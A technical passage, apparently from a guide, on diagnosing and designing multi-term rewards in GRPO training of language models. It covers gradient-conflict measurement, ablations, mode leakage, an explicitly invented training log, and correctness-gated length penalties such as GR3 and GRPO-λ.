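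Signal collapse, in which different combinations of term scores get the same advantage, is also easy to count. *LightningRL* (2026) defines a "Collapse Ratio" as the share of rollout pairs within a group whose advantages differ by less than a small threshold. Counting only pairs with different term scores is better, because two rollouts with the same score on every term should get the same advantage.

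### 4. Measure gradient conflict on a fixed batch

Each term has its own gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to raise that term. To compare two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. This is their inner product, $\langle g_1,g_2\rangle$. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_2$ changes the first term by about $\eta\langle g_1,g_2\rangle$, so the terms conflict if the inner product is negative. Dividing it by the lengths of the gradients, called their norms, gives the cosine similarity:

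$$\cos(g_1,g_2)=\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}$$

It is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with a correctness gradient of (1, 2) and a brevity gradient of (2, −2). The inner product is 1×2 + 2×(−2) = −2. The norms are 2.24 and 2.83, so the cosine is −0.32, and a step along the brevity gradient alone would lower correctness. But the gradients sum to (3, 0), and a step along this sum with learning rate $\eta$ raises correctness by $3\eta$ and brevity by $6\eta$, despite the conflict.

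If brevity has a weight of $\lambda$, the changes are $(5-2\lambda)\eta$ for correctness and $(8\lambda-2)\eta$ for brevity. Correctness gets worse only when $\lambda$ is above 2.5, and brevity only when it is below 0.25. In general, a conflicting secondary term lowers correctness when

$$\lambda\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,|\cos(g_c,g_b)|>\lVert g_c\rVert$$

where $g_c$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of correctness and the secondary term. The cosine doesn't depend on the norms, so a developer has to log those as well.

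Unequal gradient norms can do more harm than conflict between gradients. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to be helpful and harmless, with a separate gradient for each objective. The average cosine between the two gradients was positive through most of training. Their method balances the sizes of agreeing gradients and removes the opposing parts of conflicting ones. Leaving out the balancing lowered the helpfulness score by 0.38, while leaving out the conflict handling lowered it by 0.03.

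To take the measurement, a developer freezes a checkpoint and samples groups for a fixed set of prompts, using the same group size as in training. The developer then runs one backward pass per term, with the contributions $c_{k,i}$ in place of the advantages, and doesn't update the weights. Because all terms share $\sigma_R$, their gradients add up to the full gradient. At later checkpoints, the developer reuses the prompts but samples new rollouts. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) uses a similar weighted backward pass to test rewards for single tokens, with a shuffled version as a control. For reward terms, a developer can shuffle one term's scores among the rollouts of each group. If the cosine is still negative after the shuffle, the scores didn't cause it.

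### What noise does to the cosine

A batch gives only a noisy estimate of the true gradient. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) models how the two line up as the batch grows. For an unbiased estimate from $P$ groups, the expected cosine is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v/P}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of a single group's gradient divided by the squared norm of the true gradient. Suppose $v$ is 900 for both terms, and their true gradients have a cosine of −0.5. If each term has its own 100 groups, each estimate has a cosine of about 0.32 with the truth, and the measured cosine between the terms shrinks to about −0.05. With 900 groups each, it is −0.25. A value near zero can therefore mean that there is no conflict or that the batch is too small.

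Gradients in reinforcement learning have a much lower signal-to-noise ratio than those in supervised training, according to *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026). This noise also inflates gradient norms. If a gradient were pure noise, its norm would fall with the square root of the batch size. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), increasing the batch from 64 to 1,024 prompts cut the norm by a factor of about 3.7 (an exponent of −0.468), compared with 4 for pure noise. Norms are therefore comparable only at the same batch size, and most of a logged norm may be noise. A reward term with a large norm may be noisy rather than influential.

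Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* why gradients from different tasks interfere less in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, where the model copies example answers. They trained a 1.5B model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. The weight changes for different tasks had cosine similarities of about 0.1 or more in magnitude under supervised training, but the similarities averaged about 0.00001 under GRPO.

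Their explanation starts from the fact that a group's advantages add up to zero. Let $S_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout $i$, $\bar S$ the group's mean, and $\delta_i$ the difference between them. Then

$$g=\frac1G\sum_i A_i(\bar S+\delta_i)=\frac1G\sum_i A_i\delta_i$$

so the part that all rollouts share drops out. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected inner product between two tasks can't exceed $V_1V_2$, where $V$ bounds the typical size of the differences. They call this interference variance-limited. In supervised training nothing cancels, so the bound uses the norms of the full gradients. They measured those norms at about 7.1, while the differences under GRPO were about 0.01.

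A tiny inner product is therefore normal in reinforcement learning and doesn't by itself rule out conflict. The bound doesn't prove that the gradients are nearly perpendicular, because the same cancellation also shrinks their norms. To prove that, Zhu and colleagues also assume that the differences from separate tasks barely overlap, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

Their proof also requires separate tasks with independent rollouts, whereas reward terms usually score the same rollouts. If the gradients of different rollouts differ from a shared direction by roughly equal and perpendicular amounts, the cosine between two terms in one group is simply the correlation between their scores:

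$$\cos(g_1,g_2)\approx\operatorname{Corr}(r_1,r_2)$$

For correctness and brevity in the mixed group of four, that value is −0.24. Much of the cosine measured on shared rollouts may therefore duplicate information already in the scores and reflect which rollouts happened to be sampled.

Two independent sets of rollouts, $A$ and $B$, for the same prompts remove this shared noise:

$$\widehat{\cos}=\frac{\langle g_1^A,g_2^B\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle g_1^A,g_1^B\rangle\,\langle g_2^A,g_2^B\rangle}}$$

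The noise in $A$ is unrelated to the noise in $B$, so each inner product is correct on average. If either inner product under the square root is negative or close to zero, the sample is too small for a usable estimate.

Estimating the cosine between two gradients may take a large sample. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, estimated the cosine between the gradients of training problems and of a validation set twice, with different random seeds. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. They consider 0.49 good enough for ranking problems, but it is weak evidence for the sign of any one cosine. Averaging over more prompts helps. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that, for the same total number of rollouts, variance was lower with one rollout per prompt than with eight rollouts per prompt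 and an eighth as many prompts. GRPO needs a group of rollouts for each prompt to compute its advantages, so a developer with spare compute should add prompts and keep the group size the same.

Counting negative cosines between gradients is also risky, because noise alone can make about half of them negative when the true gradients are nearly perpendicular. *GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats a negative cosine between the gradients of a supervised and a reinforcement loss as a conflict, and drops the supervised loss for that step.

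### What the gradients can't show

When every response in a group is wrong, the correctness gradient is exactly zero, so a length term can harm training there without a negative cosine between the two gradients. The shares from step 3 are a better test for this failure.

A cosine over the whole model can also miss conflicts in some modules that are offset by agreement in others. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4B model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, one after another. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 57.7 during the last two stages. When they trained on all four domains together, the whole-model cosine between mathematics and question answering stayed near zero, but some modules consistently conflicted and others consistently agreed. The study compared domains, not reward terms, but computing cosines per module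 takes almost no extra compute once the gradients exist.

A gradient predicts only the effect of a small step. Near the best weights for mathematics, the gradient of the mathematics loss is almost zero, so its inner product with any other gradient is small too. A larger step can still increase that loss substantially if the loss curves steeply in the direction of the step.

More conflict does not always mean a worse run. In computer vision, *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that conflicts often became more common towards the end of training while the loss kept falling. Conflict is more worrying if the combined gradient is also small, which *GRAIN* (2026) treats as the sign that gradients from different parts of the data are cancelling out.

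Dividing by the standard deviation can also change the direction of a gradient. Yang and colleagues give an example with three equally likely answers worth 0, 1 and 3. The gradient of the average reward makes the middle answer less likely, but the normalised gradient, with groups of two, leaves its probability unchanged. This can't happen when rewards are only 0 or 1. Scores with only the mean subtracted show whether two goals conflict, while the full contributions show what the update did.

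### 5. Read samples from before and after each turning point

For each sharp bend in a curve, you can sample the checkpoints just before and after it on the same 50 prompts, most chosen at random and a few chosen because some term's score changed the most on them. You can then read the responses side by side without knowing which checkpoint wrote which. If a habit appears in 5% of responses, 50 samples have a 92% chance of including at least one case, compared with 64% for 20 samples.

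Reading the responses can reveal repeated text, skipped checks, several answers where the task requires one, and reasoning that comes after the answer. Correct responses need reading too. In *Part I*, Liu and colleagues removed many true-or-false questions from the training data because models were reaching the right answers through faulty reasoning, which a correctness reward would have reinforced.

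### 6. Remove one term at a time, with several seeds

A term may not be the cause of a fall in accuracy, even if its influence grew at the same time. New runs from a checkpoint saved before accuracy began to fall can test this, with one run using the full reward and each of the others removing one term. The removed term's weight needs to be zero, because a term with a smaller weight can have the same effect in groups whose responses score the same on every other term. If removing either of two terms alone changes nothing, a further run needs to remove both, since either one may be enough to produce the effect. Starting from a checkpoint saves compute, but the new runs keep any effects a term had earlier in training.

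If two versions perform equally well and each is trained with two seeds, there is a one in six chance that every run of the version predicted beforehand to be better will beat every run of the other. The chance falls to one in 20 with three seeds per version and one in 252 with five. Three seeds per version is a sensible minimum for a large effect.

Fang and colleagues trained each version three times, and their results happen to show how much scores can differ by chance. Two versions differed only in how they handled conflicts, but no conflicts occurred in either, so they were effectively the same algorithm. Their helpfulness scores were 5.212 and 5.193, a gap of 0.019. Fang and colleagues credit the conflict handling in their full method with a gain of 0.026, which is not much larger, although the runs behind that gain varied far less between seeds. One of their mathematics runs, 100 steps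 on a 4B model, took about 22 hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, four versions with three seeds each would take about 2,100 GPU-hours, which is why this step comes late.

### 7. Test on held-out tasks with a different scorer

The last check uses problems from outside the training data and a scorer that the model hasn't trained against, such as another model, a person or a different program for extracting answers. The choice of scorer can change the result. To reward program speed in training, Hu and colleagues compared each program's running time with the reference solution's average over four runs. In testing, they ran each program and its reference solution in eight paired rounds on the same processor core, alternating which ran first.

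If the training reward rises but the outside score doesn't, applying both scorers to the same responses can help show why. If the scorers disagree, the reward measures its goal badly. If they agree on the training problems, the reward is probably sound and the improvement hasn't carried over to new problems.

### Telling too little reasoning from too much

Accuracy can fall because responses are too short or because they are too long. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* offers a way to tell which. The researchers sample many responses to each problem and group them by final answer. The most common answer is the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of problems where the mode is correct, and mode leakage is the average share of responses that give some other answer:

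$$\text{leakage}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\big(1-p_q^{\text{mode}}\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of problems, and $p_q^{\text{mode}}$ is the share of responses that give the most common answer to problem $q$. The counts below are made up and cover 16 responses to one problem.

| Reasoning | Correct | Most common wrong answer | Other answers | Mode | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | 4 | 6 | 6 | Wrong | 62.5% |
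| About right | 13 | 2 | 1 | Correct | 18.75% |
| Too long | 9 | 3 | 4 | Correct | 43.75% |

The researchers trained three models of 1.5B to 4B parameters with length penalties of different kinds and strengths. Accuracy often peaked at a medium length. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. But mode accuracy, the share of problems on which a model's most frequent answer is correct, kept rising with length, even where ordinary accuracy had levelled off or fallen. Individual responses from the longer-reasoning models differed from the most frequent answer more often.

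In three of the four settings plotted in detail, leakage was high for short responses, lowest near the length with the best accuracy, and high again for long responses. In the fourth, it rose with length throughout. High leakage alone therefore doesn't show whether the model reasons too little or too much, and a developer has to compare the model with an earlier checkpoint or a run with a different penalty. If accuracy and mode accuracy have both fallen and leakage has risen, the model probably reasons too little. If accuracy has fallen while mode accuracy has held or risen, it probably reasons too much.

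Responses that hit the token limit need a separate count. They have no final answer, so they may count as leakage and distort this test even if the reasoning was on track. Neither diagnosis covers the case where mode accuracy falls and leakage stays low. The model then keeps giving the same wrong answer, which suggests a shortcut or a faulty answer key.

### An invented log, from symptom to cause

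The log below is invented. The reward is correctness, plus 0.2 for format, minus 0.2 × length/8,000 for every answer. Training uses GRPO with groups of eight answers and divides by each group's standard deviation. The developer has split the problems into an easier and a harder half by the starting model's success rate.

| | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
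| Correctness | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Format | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mean tokens | 3,600 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Correctness, easier half | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Correctness, harder half | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Tokens, harder half | 5,200 | 4,600 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| All-wrong groups | 18% | 18% | 26% | 40% |
| All-correct groups | 22% | 30% | 34% | 31% |
| Length term's share of advantages | 3% | 38% | 56% | 72% |

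The total ends 0.09 above where it started, because format added 0.08 and shorter answers added 0.06, while correctness took away 0.05. From the total alone, the run looks healthy with a small dip at the end. The drop in correctness is all in the harder half, where accuracy fell from 20% to 4% and answers became 71% shorter. Most of those answers were wrong from the start, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the shortening.

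By step 300, 71% of groups are uniform, and the length term accounts for 72% of the advantages despite its small weight. The length term had little influence at first because format still varied within groups. Once nearly every rollout had the right format, only length separated the rollouts in uniform groups.

On the harder half, the cosine between the correctness and length gradients is near zero. This doesn't rule out the length term as the cause, because most of those groups have no correctness gradient. In the samples, the model tries a second method at step 100 when the first one fails, but at step 300 it guesses after a few lines. Between those steps, mode accuracy on the harder half drops from 31% to 6% and leakage rises from 52% to 74%, so the model is reasoning too little. There is a similar drop on held-out problems scored with a different grader, so a grading fault is unlikely.

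The developer then restarts from step 100 with three seeds per version and measures accuracy on the harder half at step 300:

| Reward | Three seeds |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3%, 4%, 6% |
| Length term on correct answers only | 14%, 17%, 19% |
| No length term | 23%, 25%, 26% |

The length term causes the collapse. Limiting it to correct answers recovers about 60% of the drop, so most of the damage comes from its effect on wrong answers. The rest probably comes from easier problems where every answer in the group is correct, because the term still applies there and the model carries the shorter style over to harder problems. A sensible next run would start from step 100, apply the length term only to correct answers and stop dividing by the standard deviation.

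### Symptoms, causes, tests and first repairs

| Symptom | Likely causes | Deciding test | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rises, correctness doesn't | The model is learning an easier term, such as format | Plot raw terms; check accuracy among well-formed responses | Teach the format before reinforcement learning |
| Length and accuracy fall together | A length term dominates uniform groups | Split advantages by term; restart without the length term | Return to an earlier checkpoint and limit the term to correct answers |
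| Length falls, accuracy rises | Fewer long wrong answers, or more concise reasoning | Compare lengths on the same problems, split by correctness | None needed |
| Length rises, accuracy stalls or falls | Padding, or too much reasoning | Read samples; compare mode accuracy and leakage | Penalise repetition if it is padding; otherwise add a mild length cutoff |
| Many responses hit the token limit | Limit too low, or repetition loops | Raise the limit in testing only | Raise it in training if the extra tokens produce correct answers |
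| Reward rises, a different scorer shows no gain | The reward measures its goal badly | Apply both scorers to the same responses | Correct the measure before changing any weight |
| One term never improves | Its spread is small, or another term outweighs it | Compare shares of the advantage and gradient norms | Rescale the terms |
| Two terms stall and the combined gradient is small | Their gradients cancel out | Compute cosines from two independent sets of rollouts, per module | Give correctness priority in the update, for instance by gradient projection |
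| Length swings regularly around a budget | The multiplier lags behind length | Hold the multiplier constant | Add a response to the current error |
| Entropy jumps and text turns random | Exploration bonus too strong | Restart without the bonus | Remove the bonus or end it early |

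## Making secondary terms depend on correctness

A length term does the most damage when a model can earn its reward without solving the problem. *Gating* prevents this by granting the reward for one term only when another, usually correctness, is satisfied.

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the length penalty needs a gate in a model that suggests search queries. A response may be short because the user's intent was obvious, or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input. An additive length penalty treats both the same. As training with such a penalty continued, the model lost its reasoning faster than it could learn to keep its queries relevant without reasoning.

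### Paying only correct answers

The simplest gate multiplies the secondary score $s$ by correctness $c$, which is 1 or 0:

$$r=c+\lambda\,c\,s$$

A wrong answer then scores zero whatever its length or style. *StructReward* (2026) uses a gate for reasoning steps instead of length:

$$R=0.10f+0.25c+0.75\,c\,p\,(1+0.15k)$$

Here $f$ scores format, $p$ scores the match with reference steps, and $k$ scores the agreement between the last step and the final answer. A wrong answer that matches every reference step gets at most 0.10. Without the gate, the same answer would get at least 0.85, compared with 0.35 for a correct answer that matched none of the steps.

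A gate can also make the credit for correct content depend on a secondary term such as length. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a page-transcription model whose reward includes a length gate, which cuts the credit for content when the output is much too long or too short. The report avoids a separate penalty for short outputs because it could rank an empty output above one that transcribes half the page.

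Restricting a length term to correct answers doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Lee and colleagues trained two seeds this way, and one of them collapsed. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, compared several length rewards applied from the start of training. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over each set of tests, and mean response length at the last training step.

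| Length reward | Logic puzzles | Mathematics (DeepScaleR setup) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79%, 2,632 tokens | 47.2%, 3,072 tokens |
| Kimi k1.5, all answers | 9%, 33 | 0%, 9 |
| Arora and Zanette, correct answers only | 68%, 843 | 35.5%, 1,537 |
| Cutoff on correct answers | 76%, 793 | 45.8%, 1,621 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 93%, 535 | 48.0%, 1,700 |

The Kimi reward led to very short outputs on the logic puzzles at every weight from 1 down to 0.01, as expected if the weight cancels in all-wrong groups. Kimi's developers introduced this reward only after a first phase of ordinary reinforcement learning. It did far less harm in Chen and colleagues' run, where the model could already reason well.

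Yuan and colleagues added two conditions to the correctness gate. First, correct answers within a set distance of the shortest correct one (200 tokens for the logic puzzles) all got the same length reward. If every answer in a group was correct and within this distance, length had no effect on the update. Second, they switched the length reward off for any batch whose accuracy fell more than a set margin below the best so far (0.05 in the logic run). Without this second condition, performance was unstable.

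They report that responses were 33% shorter, averaged over training, in one of their three mathematics setups. Responses in the other two were 12% and 21% shorter.

### Switching the penalty on for easier prompts

A designer can also decide prompt by prompt whether length should count. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, call their version GRPO-λ. It ranks the groups in each batch by the share of correct answers and applies a length penalty only in the top 20%, about 26 of 128 groups. There, a correct answer of length $\ell$ scores

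$$r=1-0.2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-\bar\ell_c}{s_c}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell_c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the other groups a correct answer scores 1, and wrong answers score 0 everywhere. The table gives averages over five benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy | Length relative to the original |
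|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 100% |
| Correctness only | 82.3% | 98% |
| Penalty in every group, earlier checkpoint | 81.9% | 55% |
| Penalty in every group, as many steps as GRPO-λ | 68.5% | 10% |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 53% |

When every group received the penalty, accuracy began to fall after 40 steps, and on AIME 2024 it dropped from 74.1% to 32.1%. GRPO-λ was still stable at 100 steps, but at similar lengths it led the earlier checkpoint by only 1.5 points.

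The switch in GRPO-λ ranks groups by accuracy and always selects the top 20%, however accurate they are, although Dai and colleagues describe it as responding to high or low accuracy. Once a fifth of the groups are entirely correct, the penalty applies only to entirely correct groups, where its small weight no longer limits its effect. GRPO-λ therefore restricts the penalty to the easiest prompts without weakening it there. The training data probably helped too, since it contained only problems that the model had solved two to six times out of eight. The run lasted only 100 steps, so it is unclear whether the collapse was prevented or postponed.

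### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

A gate that asks whether an answer is correct needs a yes or no. Learned reward models give a continuous score, so someone would have to choose a threshold. GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), the method that Li and colleagues propose in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, avoids the threshold by multiplying the task reward $R$ by a factor that shrinks with length:

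$$\hat R=R\,S,\qquad S=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the mean length in the group and $\alpha$ is the penalty strength. At $\alpha=0.33$, a correct answer of average length scores 0.75 and one twice as long scores 0.60. A wrong answer scores zero at any length.

Li and colleagues compare the advantages under the two designs. With an additive term $\lambda S$, the advantage is

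$$A^{(+)}=\frac{(R-\mu_R)+\lambda(S-\mu_S)}{\operatorname{std}(R+\lambda S)}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the group means. The length part has the same weight $\lambda$ for every rollout, good or bad. With multiplication it becomes

$$A^{(\times)}=\frac{R\,(S-\mu_S)+\mu_S(R-\mu_R)-\operatorname{Cov}(R,S)}{\operatorname{std}(RS)}$$

The length part now has weight $R$, so it is zero for a rollout that scores zero. The covariance is the same for every rollout in the group.

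The mixed group used earlier has correct answers of 6,000 and 2,000 tokens and wrong answers of 1,000 and 5,000. GR3 gives the correct answers advantages of +0.71 and +1.25, respectively, and both wrong answers −0.98, whereas the linear penalty favoured the shorter wrong answer. If all four answers were wrong, GR3 would give each an advantage of zero.

With continuous rewards, the model can still trade quality for brevity. A response half the average length has a factor of 0.86, so it earns more reward than one twice the average length if its task reward is more than 70% as high. This trade is impossible only when the task reward is zero.

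Like other group-relative terms, GR3 allows longer answers on hard problems. It divides each answer's length by the group's mean length, which is steadier than dividing by the spread of lengths, as Arora and Zanette's penalty does. For correct answers of 1,990, 2,000 and 2,010 tokens, the rewards of the shortest and longest differ by 0.11 under their penalty at a weight of 0.2, but by 0.002 under GR3. If the group also contains wrong answers, the gap in advantages is larger under their penalty too. If every answer is correct, GRPO's own normalisation magnifies both gaps to the same size.

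**Calibration.** A large $\alpha$ can make a good answer look worse than its group. Li and colleagues therefore ask that a response with the group's highest task reward and average length should not have a negative advantage:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha}\ge\mu_{\hat R}$$

where $\mu_{\hat R}$ is the group's mean rescaled reward. They test candidate values early in training and choose the largest $\alpha$ that satisfies this in nearly all groups, for example 99.9%. When every answer has the top reward, the condition fails unless all the lengths are equal, so they filter those groups out.

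The condition protects a correct answer of average length from a negative advantage, but a long correct answer can still get one. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct and the average factor among them is 0.75. At $\alpha=0.33$, a correct answer gets a negative advantage once it is about 2.3 times the mean length. If 15 of 16 are correct, the threshold drops to about 1.3 times the mean length.

In a sweep on a 1.5B model, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 34.9% at $\alpha=1$, 45.2% at 0.33 and 43.2% at 0.1. Responses averaged 6,316, 8,381 and 10,759 tokens, respectively. Weakening the penalty by lowering $\alpha$ from 0.33 to 0.1 made the responses longer without making them more accurate.

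### GR3's results

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4%, 13,213 | 39.4%, 14,032 | 89.8%, 6,385 | 92.1%, 3,994 |
| GRPO on correctness | 57.1%, 11,079 | 44.7%, 12,540 | 90.3%, 7,256 | 92.1%, 5,006 |
| GR3 | 60.1%, 7,923 | 46.9%, 8,582 | 93.0%, 3,090 | 94.0%, 1,764 |

GR3's responses were shorter and more accurate on all four. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter responses concentrate the reward on the steps that matter. Shorter responses also hit the 16,384-token training limit less often, which may explain part of the gain. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the 7B model's responses were 32% shorter than GRPO's, while its score fell from 42.4 to 41.6.

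For chat, they used a learned reward model, subtracted its score for a reference answer from its score for the response, and passed the difference through a sigmoid to keep $R$ between 0 and 1. Under GRPO, Qwen3-8B's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to 90.6, and its responses doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Under GR3, the score rose to 92.8 with 1,178 tokens. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, GR3 raised Qwen3-4B's score from 40.1 to 44.1, whereas GRPO lowered it to 33.9, so some of what the GRPO model had learned was evidently padding.

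The chat runs used an $\alpha$ of 0.00133, at which doubling an average response's length lowers its reward by about 0.1%. Such a small penalty may work because the sigmoid flattens out. Early in training, a response that ties the reference scores 0.50 and one that leads by 1 point scores 0.73, so length hardly matters. Later, when responses lead by 7 or 8 points, they all score above 0.999, and a moderate difference in length outweighs the extra point. Response length in these runs rose at first and then fell, which fits this explanation.

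Li and colleagues also tried penalising length only when the learned reward exceeded a threshold. Every threshold they tested did worse than plain GRPO and made responses too short. They blame the jump at the threshold, where a slightly better response incurs a penalty. If they kept the same $\alpha$, however, that jump was only about 0.001, so it could matter only between responses with nearly equal scores.

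### How a correct-only penalty fell to 60.5% on MATH-500

Li and colleagues compared GR3 with other length rewards after 800 steps on a 1.5B model.

| Length reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0%, 12,885 | 87.2%, 5,788 |
| Cutoff at 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 | 86.5%, 1,438 |
| Cutoff at 8,000 tokens | 34.8%, 6,684 | 87.6%, 2,918 |
| Correct-only, weight 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 | 76.0%, 1,349 |
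| Correct-only, weight 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0%, 8,760 | 88.7%, 2,405 |

The correct-only penalty is Arora and Zanette's. It spared the hard benchmark and ruined the easier one. Asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90° around the origin, the trained model wrote one line of faulty trigonometry and answered −2i. (The answer is −2 + 7i.)

Shorter answers alone can't explain the accuracy loss, because the 4,000-token cutoff produced answers almost as short on MATH-500 and kept 86.5% accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to dividing by the spread of lengths. All-correct groups probably contributed, since accuracy still fell 11 points with a weight of 0.01. GR3 filters those groups out, so if the correct-only runs didn't, the comparison changes two things at once. The runs also used GRPO's normalisation, unlike Arora and Zanette's own code.

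Yuan and colleagues found a similar loss with this penalty. In their three mathematics setups, MATH-500 accuracy was 12 to 24 points lower than without a length reward.

### When nearly every answer is correct

In an all-correct group, the gate is open for every rollout and length again determines the whole advantage. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, a report on two models built by a single researcher, proves that the trouble starts earlier. In Vollmer's reward, a correct answer scores 1 if it is no longer than the median correct answer and $1-\lambda$ if it is longer. If a share $q$ of the correct answers are short, the long ones get a negative advantage when the group's accuracy $p$ satisfies

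$$p>\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda(1-q)}$$

With $\lambda$ and $q$ both at 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, the six short correct answers score 1, the six long correct ones score 0.5 and the four wrong ones score 0. The mean is 0.5625, so the update makes the long correct answers less likely. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, which Vollmer didn't do, wouldn't change this.

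During training, the number of problems the model solved out of 33 from a February 2026 competition rose from four to 14 at step 50, then fell to eight by step 78. Vollmer attributes the drop to these negative advantages. The length budget had also shrunk to 1,240 tokens by then, which may have contributed, so the evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best.

Vollmer raises any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. In an all-correct group, advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26 become +1.26, +0.63, 0 and 0. This weakens the pressure towards brevity but doesn't remove it, because making short answers more likely leaves less probability for long ones. Vollmer used the rule for later models but never used it to retrain the model that had declined.

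*DRPO* instead compares correct answers only with each other. Each gets a positive weight proportional to $\exp(r_\ell/\kappa)$, where $r_\ell$ falls with length and $\kappa$ controls how much length matters. For correct answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, with $r_\ell=1-\ell/8{,}000$ and $\kappa=0.2$, the weights are 1.49, 1.09 and 0.43. The longest answer gets less reinforcement, but the update never pushes its probability down. On the easy benchmark GSM8K, DRPO shortened a 1.5B model's responses by 77% with a 1.1% loss in performance, while the closest baseline shortened them by 68% with a 4.3% loss.

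### Negative rewards, rare successes and faulty graders

Multiplying the correctness reward by a length factor works only if failure scores zero. *MAGE* (2026) gives an agent +10 for success and −10 for failure, and keeps its length penalty separate. If a designer multiplied those rewards by GR3's factor at $\alpha=0.33$, a failure of half the average length would score −8.6 and one of twice the average length would score −6.0, so the model would learn to make its failures longer.

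*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) avoids this by scaling the answer score to between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by a length factor. The −2 penalty for a badly formatted response is not multiplied by the length factor.

Suppose wrong answers earn 0.1 for format and the length factor multiplies the total reward. In a group where every answer is wrong, length then determines the whole advantage. The length factor should therefore multiply only the correctness term, with the format reward added afterwards.

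Gates also give little signal when success is rare. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 15% of groups of 16 responses contain a correct answer, but only 1.1% contain at least two, which the update needs to compare the lengths of correct answers. Wen and colleagues similarly note that their length limit works when a group has a correct response under the limit and another response over it.

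A term gated on correctness has no effect when every attempt fails. This is useful for a brevity term, because the model gains nothing by giving up early. But it defeats the purpose of a term meant to help the model find its first solution, such as credit for partial progress or an exploration bonus. It therefore makes sense to gate the terms that a model could earn by giving up, and to leave the others ungated at least until successes are common.

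A gate also repeats every mistake of the correctness check. In *Read Before You Use* (2026), the model that judged answers during training agreed with a second judge on 85.7% of 300 responses. This suggests that errors are common enough to matter, though it doesn't give an error rate, because either judge can be wrong.

Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hard problems, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. Then 14.5% of answers pass, and about two thirds of those are wrong. A length term applied only to accepted answers favours the shortest of them. On hard problems, a loose checker can therefore bring back the pressure towards short wrong answers that this restriction was meant to remove.

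### Why a length penalty can't leave the goal unchanged

One kind of extra reward is certain not to change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and reward each step from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. They proved that adding $F$ never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

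Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. If each step towards the goal earns 3 extra points, a step forward and a step back together earn 1 point, so the bicycle does best by going back and forth forever. If the extra reward is instead the change in a potential that goes 0, 3, 6, 9 along the road, a step back loses an extra 3 points. The round trip then loses 2 points in total, the same as without the extra reward.

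A language model's states are the prompt and the text written so far. With $\gamma=1$, the extra rewards over a response of $T$ tokens add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

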